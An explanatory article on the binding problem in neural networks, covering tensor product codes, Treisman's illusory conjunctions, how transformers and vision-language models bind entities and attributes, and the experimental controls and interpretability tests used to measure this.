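# The binding problem in neural networks: testing whether separately encoded features are bound together

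## What the binding problem is

The binding problem is how to represent which features belong to the same object, as well as which features are present. A feature is a single property, such as "red" or "square". Psychologists and brain theorists raised the problem first, but it also applies to artificial neural networks, because a network can accurately encode every feature in a scene without encoding any information about how they pair up.

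One scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a red circle and a blue square. Suppose a network gives each feature its own coordinate and represents a scene by adding the vectors of its objects.

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **red square + blue circle** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
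| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **red circle + blue square** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Both scenes produce the vector (1, 1, 1, 1). Any later part of the network that receives only this vector must give the same answer for both scenes, however large or well trained it is.

Spreading each feature over many units does not help, because adding the feature vectors still loses which features belong together. Let red, blue, square and circle be any four vectors r, b, s and c. A red square with a blue circle is (r + s) + (b + c), and a red circle with a blue square is (r + c) + (b + s). These sums are equal whatever the vectors are. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) observed that connectionist models, as people then called neural networks, had traditionally represented "A and B" by adding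 the patterns for A and B. He also noted that such sums stay distinct if no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. The four objects in the table fail this condition, since the red square's vector equals red circle plus blue square minus blue circle.

### Multiplying features within an object

Smolensky's remedy keeps addition for putting objects together and uses multiplication to tie the features inside each object. The tensor product of a vector v with n entries and a vector w with m entries is the n-by-m grid of all products of an entry of v with an entry of w. Write red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and likewise square as (1, 0) and circle as (0, 1). The product of red and square is then a 2-by-2 matrix with a single 1, in the red row and the square column. Adding the matrices of the two objects in each scene gives:

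| | Red square and blue circle: square | circle | Red circle and blue square: square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scene with the red square gives the identity matrix, and the scene with the red circle gives the matrix with its ones off the diagonal. Multiplying the vector for red by the matrix picks out the top row, which gives the shape of the red object: (1, 0), or square, in the first scene and (0, 1), or circle, in the second. Each entry is also the number of objects with that color and shape, so a scene with two red squares would have a 2 in the top-left corner.

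The coordinates above give each combination its own unit, but the method works just as well with distributed codes, in which no single unit stands for a colour, a shape or a combination. Let red and square both be (1, 1), in their separate colour and shape spaces, and let blue and circle both be (1, −1). The red square and blue circle sum to a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the red circle and blue square sum to one with rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). Multiplying either matrix by red still gives the right shape, at twice its length. Smolensky shows that the parts can be recovered with complete accuracy as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity, and that beyond this point the representation degrades gradually.

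Giving each combination of features its own coordinate takes many more coordinates than giving each feature its own. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 coordinates if each feature has one, but 64 if each colour-shape pair has one. Adding eight sizes raises these totals to 24 for separate features and 512 for colour-shape-size combinations.

A tensor product code can still be ambiguous, depending on which vectors it multiplies. If a designer multiplies red by a vector meaning "colour" and square by a vector meaning "shape", does the same for blue and circle, and then adds the products, both scenes contain red-as-colour, blue-as-colour, square-as-shape and circle-as-shape, so the ambiguity returns. Smolensky finds the same problem with the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. If the code ties each letter only to its position in the string, the sum of ax and by equals the sum of bx and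 ay, because the code records that "a" came first in some string but not which one.

### Origins in psychology and brain theory

In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that the conventional theory of the brain, in which active cells stand for features, had no way to express relations between those cells, such as the fact that they represent parts of the same object. He proposed that correlations in the timing of signals rapidly switch synapses on and off. The timing of cells' firing would then indicate which cells belong together.

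Liat Goldfarb and Anne Treisman later pointed out a problem for any account that relies on timing alone. In a scene with a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, the cells for "red" would have to fire in time with both the cells for "square" and the cells for "circle". The "square" and "circle" cells would then fire in time with each other, so timing would no longer separate the objects.

Treisman had by then found that people also make binding errors. According to her 1980 feature integration theory, the visual system registers colours, shapes and movements early and in parallel, but joins them into objects only when attention falls on the location they share. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in 1982 by flashing a display of four objects and two black digits for a fifth of a second. In 18% of trials, people reported an object that wrongly combined features from two of the displayed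 objects, an error called an illusory conjunction. R.M., a patient with parietal lobe damage, made these errors in 23% of trials with simple coloured letters, even when he could look for ten seconds.

In a later experiment, the errors disappeared when Treisman told people that an orange triangle, a blue oval and a black circle were a carrot, a lake and a tyre. People can use their knowledge of what carrots look like to pair a colour with a shape when they have failed to do so perceptually. Similarly, a neural network could pass any test that uses familiar combinations by relying on learned associations instead of binding the features it is shown.

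How the brain solves the problem remains largely open, according to Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn posed the challenge for neural networks in 1988. They argued that connectionist models were fundamentally inadequate for representing symbolic structures such as sentences and trees, in which the same parts in a different arrangement make a different whole. Smolensky began his work on tensor products as a reply, and he partly answered them by proving that a network can represent such structures. But he constructed his representations by hand, so his proof doesn't show whether or how a network that learns from data comes to represent them.

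### What changes in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation. Each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query vector from the activation at one token, and key vectors from the activations at that token and the ones before it. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's token. The layer turns the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average the value vectors computed from the same tokens, and adds the result to the residual stream of the query's token. The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

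Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tell a language model in a short text that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob is in. Alice and Bob are the entities, and the countries are their attributes. To answer "Bangkok", the model must represent that Thailand goes with Bob.

Here each of the four words has its own token, so they do not collapse into the single vector (1, 1, 1, 1) at the outset. The same problem can return when the model looks up the answer. If each activation held only the meaning of its own word and the model ignored word order, a text that puts Alice in Thailand and Bob in France would produce the same collection of vectors as the original. Attention computes a weighted average over that collection, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. A question about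 Bob would therefore fetch the same mixture from both texts. To tell the texts apart, the model needs something that links the token for Bob to the token for Thailand. This could be their positions or information that earlier layers have written into the activations.

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. If a patch lies wholly on the red square, its activation already contains both redness and squareness. Many of these models also compute a summary token for the whole picture. The binding problem fully arises in this token because a single vector has to represent every object in the scene, so Huang and colleagues measure the summary token and the patch tokens separately.

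### Probes and activation patching

The simplest test is to ask the model a question and mark the answer. Two further tools look at the activations themselves.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether the picture contains a red square, while the network stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on pictures it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. As Huang and colleagues say of their own probes, success does not establish that the network uses the information. A probe may also fail when the information is present, because it is too simple for the code. In the 2-by-2 matrices above, "red square" has its own entry, so a probe that only takes weighted sums can detect it. In other codes, the same probe might fail where one that multiplies coordinates would succeed.

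Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on a target text and on a source text with different names and countries. They replace the activations at one word of the target, at all layers, with those at the corresponding word of the source, and then ask the model questions about the text. If the answers don't change, the replaced activations played no part in them. If every answer now fits the source text, those activations held all the information that determined the answers. Actual results fall between these extremes, and the pattern of changed answers indicates what was stored at that word. Feng and Steinhardt also hold the rest of the target text's activations fixed, so the replacement cannot affect the activations at later words. Their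 experiments therefore test where the information is stored once the model has read the text, not how it got there.

### Fused codes, shared tags and shared places

A network could solve the binding problem with a fused code, in which one activation represents a combination of features. The code for "red square" then differs from the sum of the codes for red and square. Tensor products are the worked-out example. If the fused codes for all the objects in a scene are added into one vector, that vector still preserves which features belong together, up to the limits of its capacity.

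Feng and Steinhardt report something close to this, which they call direct binding, in a multiple-choice task. The model read two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", and then had to give the letter that fitted a film review. They copied in activations from a run where the letters were swapped, taking only those at the end of the option lines (for "Negative", the fragment "ative" and the space after it). This almost completely switched the answers, although the text at those tokens was identical in both runs. That is good evidence that one activation held both the option and its letter. It doesn't show whether the activation held them as a product or simply side by side, and they saw the effect in a single task, with an instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model.

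The alternative is a shared tag. The codes for Alice and France stay separate, at separate tokens, but both carry the same added tag, while Bob and Thailand carry a different one. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt's binding ID hypothesis proposes tags of this kind, and von der Malsburg's correlated firing can be understood as a tag encoded in the timing of activity. The objection about the red square and the red circle does not apply to a transformer, because the word "red" occurs at two tokens and each occurrence can have its own tag.

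But if the network adds the tags to the tokens' activations, they identify the pairs only while those activations stay separate. Suppose Alice and France share the tag t, and Bob and Thailand share the tag u. The four activations then sum to the four word vectors plus 2t plus 2u. The sum is the same if Thailand carries t and France carries u. A model could therefore bind each person to the right country across its tokens and lose every pairing in a summary vector that only adds the activations.

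The simplest arrangement is to store features in the same place. In an image, one patch's activation can contain "red" and "square" as independent components, linked only by being in the same vector. This works as long as the patch covers one object. If the patch straddles the edge between a red square and a blue circle, its activation is the ambiguous sum from the beginning of this section. Huang and colleagues also use location in their definitions, where it often distinguishes two objects that are otherwise alike. In a text, the corresponding arrangement relies on position. Bob's country is the one nearest to his name, or the one mentioned second among the countries if Bob is second among the names. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent positions of the names and countries inside the model and found little change in the answers, which is evidence against bare token position as the link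 in their task. Rank in the list is harder to rule out, since an activation can still encode "second" when its apparent position changes.

Whether these encodings count as a "unified representation" depends on the definition. Under a strict definition, a single activation must stand for the combination, so only a fused code qualifies. Two tagged activations are two representations plus a rule for matching them, and two features in one vector only share a location. Under a looser definition, the network's state must determine the pairing and later computation must use it. Tags meet this definition. A shared location meets it only where the network uses location to determine which features belong together, which it often should not do, because a token late in a sentence may encode every name that came before it.

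Huang and colleagues propose a formal measure that is even more permissive. It counts all information in a representation about which objects are present, regardless of whether the network uses that information or how it is encoded, be it as a tensor product, a set of slots or anything else. By that measure, a model that tags Alice and France has bound them, even if no activation in it represents Alice-in-France.

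## Pairings given in the context and associations stored in the weights

A language model can connect two things because the current text connects them or because it learned the connection in training. It needs both kinds of connection to infer that Alice lives in Paris from the sentence "Alice lives in the capital city of France", which Feng and Steinhardt use. The model didn't learn where this Alice lives in training, so it has to take the link between Alice and France from the text and hold it in its activations. The text doesn't mention Paris, so the link between France and Paris has to come from the weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. If Thailand replaces France in the sentence, the model has to link Alice to Thailand instead, but the associations in its weights stay the same.

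The pairing of Alice with France is an in-context binding. France and Paris are an example of lexical encoding, an association that the model stores with a word. Compounds such as "polar bear" and "hot dog" are lexical encodings too, but there the words together name a single thing. A hot dog is not a dog that is hot, so a model cannot work out the meaning by applying "hot" to "dog". (Some researchers also use "lexical" for a way of retrieving in-context pairings by the queried word, which is a different matter.)

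A wrong answer can come from an error in matching the pairings given in the context or in recalling an association stored in the weights. Suppose that Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Alice lives in. The answer "Bangkok" suggests that the model matched Alice with Bob's country, while "Lyon" suggests that it found the right country but recalled the wrong capital.

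### How a model recalls a stored fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the standard account of factual recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two early models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

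In one experiment, researchers blocked attention from the last token to other parts of a statement such as "Beats Music is owned by", a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation, "is owned by", therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

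By then, the activation at the last token of the subject holds much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues converted this activation into scores for tokens, using the same step that turns the model's final activation into a prediction, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's input embeddings instead, only 4% did in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J.

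Most of this enrichment comes from the early layers' feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. In GPT-2, switching off these networks ten layers at a time reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

Attention then extracts the fact needed to complete the statement. In 68% of the GPT-2 examples, the final answer was the top word in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention was not simply copying the top word from there. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer) also encoded the link between subject and answer in its own weights. Converting activations into words shows only approximately what they hold,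 especially in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not depend on this conversion.

Enrichment is a problem when using probes to look for binding. A probe might decode "yellow" from the activation at "banana" even when the text doesn't mention colour. If the text does describe the banana as yellow, the same probe will succeed whether or not the model used that description.

### Words and phrases that become one unit

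Models also store whole words that they receive in pieces. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness", for example, into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which has the word's meaning. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Tokens to Words* that models use an inner lexicon to assemble such words at their last token.

The first experiment used Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with 10,000 English words and a matching set of nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy from the activation at the last token, but with only 61% accuracy at the second-to-last token of longer words. A classifier that merely detected tokens that often occur together should have done well at both positions.

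They then took the activation at the last token of a word and inserted it, as a single vector, into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from the best layers, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, though it had never received such a vector as input. For 23% of the words, no layer's activation worked, so the lexicon may not cover them.

The feed-forward networks again play a large part, this time in joining the pieces of a word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the feed-forward outputs that carried the complete word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. The share of words that they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect. They also split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy fell from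 88% to 74% when they removed random outputs, and to 41% when they removed those that carried the country's name. The model therefore often has to assemble a country's name before it can retrieve the capital.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found possible evidence of the same process. They trained probes to identify, from a token's activation, that token and the ones just before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or a well-known name, these probes became much less accurate within the first few layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the activation at "Wars" would lose information about "Star" and even about "Wars" itself. They suggest that the model overwrites information about the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

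The method gives each sequence an erasure score, which is high when the sequence's own tokens become harder to read between layers 1 and 9 but the tokens just before it do not. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 45% of the sequences the method picked out for Llama-2-7B were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the articles' multi-token words, so a low score is weak evidence that a model does not store a phrase. For Llama-3-8B, which has a larger token vocabulary, the method picked out longer phrases such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

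Later work located the process more precisely. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching and traced the merging of English word pieces in Llama-2-7B to layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own vector. Something similar may happen with longer expressions, since *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reports that idioms take on their figurative meaning in the early layers of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model.

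A merged unit such as "hot dog" is also a fused code, a single activation that represents a combination. Finding a fused code therefore does not show that a model can bind features in context, because the model may have learned that combination during training.

### Controls against stored associations

A model given "The banana is yellow and the strawberry is red" can correctly output that the banana is yellow without binding anything, because its weights may already associate bananas with yellow. One check is to delete the sentence and ask again. If the model still answers "yellow", the test cannot show that it used the text. But a wrong answer without the text does not prove that the model bound the color to the fruit when the text was present, since the word "yellow" alone may be enough for a weak stored association to produce the right answer.

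A better test pairs entities and attributes at random. With two people and two countries, a model that relies on stored associations should be right about half the time. A small sample can still favour some pairings by chance, but a researcher can prevent this by using every attribute equally often with every entity. If Alice and Bob swap countries in half the texts, a model that registers only which words are present will be right about Alice exactly half the time. The training data for a probe need the same balance. If most red objects in the training pictures are squares, a probe for "red square" can do well by detecting red. Even with balanced pairings, a model can match the first name with the first country, so the order of names and countries needs separate tests.

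Invented words also help, because a model should have no stored colour for a "dax". But when Kaplan and colleagues introduced typos into ordinary words, Llama-2-7B still recovered the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, so a model may well associate an invented word one letter away from "banana" with yellow. Failures with invented words are also harder to interpret, since the model may have bound the colour correctly but represented the word poorly. Feucht and colleagues tested only known entities, and they leave open what happens with fictional towns or people who are not famous.

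The most informative control uses pairings that contradict what the model has learned. Suppose a text says that the banana in a story is blue and the strawberry is purple. The question "What colour is the banana?" then has three likely answers, each with a different explanation.

| Answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| blue | The model used the pairing in the text |
| purple | The model used a colour from the text but paired it wrongly |
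| yellow | The model used its stored association |

A model that picks a colour from the text at random would output "blue" and "purple" equally often. To show binding, a model has to output "blue" clearly more often than "purple", and the reverse when the text swaps the two colours. "Yellow" is harder to interpret, because a model might represent the pairing in the text correctly and still answer from an association stored in its weights.

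### What happens when text and memory conflict

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied conflicts between the prompt and stored facts, using 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, favoured the false answer from the prompt over the stored fact in 96% of cases. Pythia-6.9B, a larger research model, favoured the stored fact more often, in 30% of cases. The stored fact was also favoured more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, in almost 45% of cases for the most similar pairs in Pythia.

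They then looked for the attention heads that helped make the model answer with the stored fact. Two heads stood out in GPT-2 small. Both attended to the false answer, "Google" in the example, and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". Multiplying both heads' attention to that word by five raised the share of answers that gave the stored fact from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia also brought the share to 50%. The text stayed the same, so the answer alone cannot show whether the model had represented what the text said.

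These prompts are a weak test of binding, though. They mention only one product and one company, and the second sentence repeats the first up to the missing word. A model can complete the second sentence by copying from the first, without working out which company goes with which product.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main results and found signs that copying does matter. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 small gave the stored fact in about 50% of cases, compared with 5% for the original format. They used different sets of prompts for the two formats and filtered the questions further, so the change of format may not explain the whole difference. Changing the opening word from "Redefine" to "Fact Check" had a much smaller effect, lowering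 the rate to 3%.

They also found problems in the original data. GPT-2 small had stored the relevant fact for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only stored facts. Many product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", contained the answer. Changing the two attention heads made the model give the stored fact more often than the answer in the text, but mainly in the product categories where such names were common. In most other categories, the model still gave the answer in the text more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads raised the share of answers that matched the stored fact only from 15% to 22%.

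*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that heads which favour the text and heads which favour memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. This also casts doubt on the idea that a few heads determine whether the model uses the text or memory.

The behaviour itself looks more stable. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with a single source of context and nothing in the prompt to call up the stored fact. Four followed the context in 94–100% of cases, with little difference between facts of low and high certainty. This makes texts that contradict stored facts practical for testing binding, since the stored facts should seldom replace answers drawn from the text. But the text needs at least two entities with different attributes, or copying will again be enough to answer correctly.

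The same paper cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that even an irrelevant passage before the question made six models depart from their trained answer in over 60% of cases. If a model stops calling the banana yellow after reading about a blue one, the cause may therefore be the presence of a passage rather than its content, so the evidence for binding has to come from the model's preference for blue over purple.

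### Is "red fire truck" bound afresh or looked up?

Some phrases are hard to classify as either pairings given in the context or associations stored in the weights. "Fire truck" is probably a stored compound, and many fire trucks are red. Given "the red fire truck", a model might attach "red" to the truck as it would any other colour. It might also use a stored association between fire trucks and red, or retrieve the whole phrase as a unit. None of the experiments above shows which of these happens.

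A speaker can store a phrase whole even if they could also build it from its parts. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that people shorten "don't" more in the common phrase "I don't know" than in the rarer "I don't go". This would be hard to explain if "don't" always had the same representation. Similarly, a model that correctly handles "green fire truck" can bind a colour to a fire truck, but it may still handle "red fire truck" by retrieving a stored association.

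Finding "red" in the activation at "truck" is also not enough. Attention could carry it there in either case, because "truck" is the first token at which the whole phrase is available.

Another test is whether the vector for a phrase can be predicted from the vectors for its parts. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) uses this test and scores phrases by how close the prediction comes. With one way of computing the vectors, names scored low, as expected if they are stored as units. With another, ordinary phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the dog", also scored low, although people usually regard them as built from their parts.

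Four phrases allow a more controlled comparison. Take the activations at the last token of each and calculate

(red fire truck − green fire truck) − (red tractor − green tractor).

Suppose the vectors for "green fire truck" and "red tractor" are subtracted from the sum of those for "red fire truck" and "green tractor". If the model only adds a colour vector to an object vector, the result is zero. If it also adds a special vector for "red fire truck", that vector remains. But the result can also be non-zero if the model binds by multiplication, as in Smolensky's tensor products, because it is then the product of (red − green) and (fire truck − tractor). A non-zero result therefore does not prove that the model stores the phrase. To suggest that it does, the result would have to be larger than for equally distinct but unfamiliar combinations, such as those with "purple" in place of "red".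 Even then, it would not show that the model uses the stored phrase to answer questions.

An intervention like Kaplan and colleagues' could test this directly. A researcher would remove the feed-forward outputs at "truck" that carry the whole phrase, leave attention untouched, and ask about the truck's colour. If the model was looking the phrase up, the removal should damage its answers about the red fire truck much more than removing equally large outputs damages its answers about a green one. If it still answers equally well about both, it did not need the stored phrase. Finding the right outputs would be harder than for "eating", because the model has no single-token vector for "red fire truck" to compare them with.

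The model could also get the colour right because its weights associate fire trucks with red. The test therefore has to measure how much more strongly the model favours "red" after "the red fire truck" than after "the fire truck". If the intervention removes most of that difference and the green truck keeps its colour, the model was looking up the phrase.

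## Behavioural tests and what errors reveal

A question tests binding only if the model cannot answer it from the features alone. A model with no binding can answer "Is there a red square?" by saying yes whenever a picture contains something red and something square. This strategy fails only when the two features belong to different objects, which seldom happens by chance. Suppose half the test pictures contain a red square, and the rest show two objects, neither of them a red square, with colours and shapes drawn at random from eight of each. The strategy is wrong on about 2.5% of the pictures without a red square, so it scores almost 99% overall.

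The score drops to 50% if the test uses only the two scenes with swapped colours. Both scenes contain red and a square, so a model that checks for each feature separately always answers yes. Such a model does no better when it sees one scene and has to choose between "a red square and a blue circle" and "a red circle and a blue square", because both captions name the same four features.

Open questions need a different baseline, which depends on how many candidates the input contains. If the model has to name the colour of the square in a picture with two colours, guessing between those two is right half the time, whereas a blind guess among eight colours is right 12.5% of the time. If a text contains eight people and eight jobs, guessing which job a person has is right one time in eight.

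### Pictures in which objects share features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, used visual search, a test from psychology. In the easy version, the model has to detect a single green circle among red circles. In the hard version, it has to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Both colours and both letters are present whether or not the target is, so the model cannot detect the target just by knowing which features are present.

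GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were tested with 4 to 50 distractors. None made errors in the easy version. In the hard version, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects rose. Because they made no errors in the easy version, the number of objects alone did not cause the errors in the hard one. These models date from 2024, so their error rates do not describe current models.

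A model could find the target in the hard version without binding if it counted each feature perfectly. Without the target, a picture contains exactly as many Ls as red things, and a green L adds an L without adding anything red. Counting is unlikely to have helped much here, since in another experiment the same models became much less accurate at counting when there were about six or more objects. Counting features can't distinguish the two scenes with swapped colours, because each feature occurs once in both.

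Campbell and colleagues also varied how many features the objects shared. They counted "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mispairs the features might report a yellow X, much like the illusory conjunctions that Treisman and Schmidt found in people. The models had to list every object in pictures containing 8 to 15 of them, and the score was the number of edits needed to correct the list. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

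This supports a binding explanation, but the score mixes several kinds of error. For example, leaving out an object also counts as an edit. The researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how varied the colours and shapes were, which may have made the pictures harder or easier in other ways.

Dividing a picture into separate images gives more direct evidence that objects interfere with each other. In a test with three pairs of objects, GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of trials when the pairs shared one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own. GPT-4o went from 97% to 100%. The other two models scored 100% even with a single image, so not every model had this problem, even in 2024.

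Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors also suggest that a network reuses the same codes for green and for X across objects. If it had an unrelated code for every combination, we would not expect it to confuse a green X with a yellow one.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from 2025. They showed the model single coloured letters and compared its activations at the patch containing the letter. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had moderately similar activations. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused feature codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from unrelated codes.

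But a tensor product can give a similar pattern if its feature vectors overlap. Suppose all the vectors have length one, and red and blue have a dot product of 0.5, as do square and circle. The product codes for red square and red circle then have a dot product of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while those for red square and blue circle have a dot product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Moderate similarity between objects that share a feature therefore doesn't rule out a fused code.

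When Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with it. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on pictures of 50 letters with at most one target. One version answered directly. The other first listed the objects one at a time, giving the coordinates, shape and colour of each. Both became nearly perfect, but only the second stayed accurate when the researchers added more targets, which should have made the task easier. The direct version had evidently learned some regularity in the training pictures instead of learning to find the target. High accuracy can be misleading even on a question that seems to require binding, unless the test pictures differ from the training pictures in a way that removes such regularities.

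Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) report in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that vision-language models bind features using a spatial index that does not depend on what the features are, and that binding errors come from failures of this mechanism. A model that makes a binding error may therefore still have a binding mechanism that failed on that picture.

### Texts in which things move

Text tests of entity tracking also require the model to update the pairings as well as hold them. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) give the model a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains".

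They designed the task after finding that an earlier result by Li and colleagues was much weaker than it looked. Probes had recovered the state of about 75% of the entities in a text about beakers of coloured liquid. But in 87.6% of cases, the beaker had not changed or had ended up empty, and an instruction to drain it was often enough to show that it was empty. The probes were right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the others.

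Kim and Schuster therefore chose objects that are equally plausible in any box, and left out any operation that simply empties a box. They also compared the models with a strong baseline that picks objects at random from the clauses mentioning the box in question. Of the models they tested without further training, which included GPT-3 and Flan-T5, only GPT-3.5 could follow the changes.

If no operation affects a box, the model can copy its contents from the opening description, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) treats these cases as trivial. Although they don't test whether the model can track changes, it must still copy the contents of the right box out of seven. A model that fails only on boxes whose contents have changed may therefore have bound the original contents correctly and failed at the update.

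Later models no longer show the failures of 2023. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room, and gave the same stories to 48 people. Readers had 40 seconds for the story and 15 for the question. When they had to write down where an object was, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object to 65% with three. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, stayed close to perfect at every level of difficulty, so more recent large models probably do well on such stories too.

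Replacing the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with unlikely items such as a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so stored associations do not explain these results.

Drożdż and Heilbron also report that a model with only 410 million parameters, from the Pythia family of research models, reaches human level. This claim is less secure because the test only requires the model to assign a higher probability to the correct continuation than to a wrong one. In one example, Mia moves a key from a drawer to a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a box never mentioned in the story. A model can assign this continuation a lower probability by tracking which places the story mentions, without linking any of them to the key.

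A test's format can also hide an ability. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, another open family, gave the right continuation the higher probability in 88.5% of trials before it was trained to follow instructions. But models without such training did no better than chance when they had to write the answer. Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions greatly improved its written answers but not its choices between continuations.

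A model may answer correctly using a method that fails on other questions. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models handle "Remove the jar from Box 2" by attaching a tag that suppresses "jar" as an answer in general, not just for Box 2. From this they predicted several kinds of error that existing tests had missed, and confirmed them in the models' answers.

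### CLIP and captions with swapped words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known case of a network that seems to ignore binding. One encoder turns an image into a single vector, and another does the same for a caption. The cosine of the angle between the vectors indicates how well the image and caption match.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP and three similar models on 28,748 choices between a correct caption and one with swapped attributes. For one photo, the options were "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%, where chance is 50%. These scores may overstate binding, since a model can reject an "open cat" as implausible without using the photo.

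Standard benchmarks had not exposed the problem. They test whether a model can find the right caption for an image in a large collection, where few captions mention the same things. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions, most models did only slightly worse. CLIP is trained on the same kind of matching, which does little to teach it to use word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that such models often treat a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection.

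A wrong choice between captions can arise in either encoder or in the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated these possibilities using computer-generated scenes. They first confirmed the failure on three datasets, where CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 56%, 51% and 50% of the time.

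They then trained linear probes on each encoder's vectors separately, to name the colour or other attribute of a particular object in a two-object scene. On combinations held out of the training data, the probes were right 95–99% of the time for images and 99–100% for text. The paper compares this with random guessing among four or eight attributes. The probes also clearly beat the roughly 50% accuracy possible with a code that contained only features, by guessing between the two attributes present. In one dataset, attributes depended on whether an object was on the left or right, but the probes still reached 95% on images from a version the researchers made without this shortcut.

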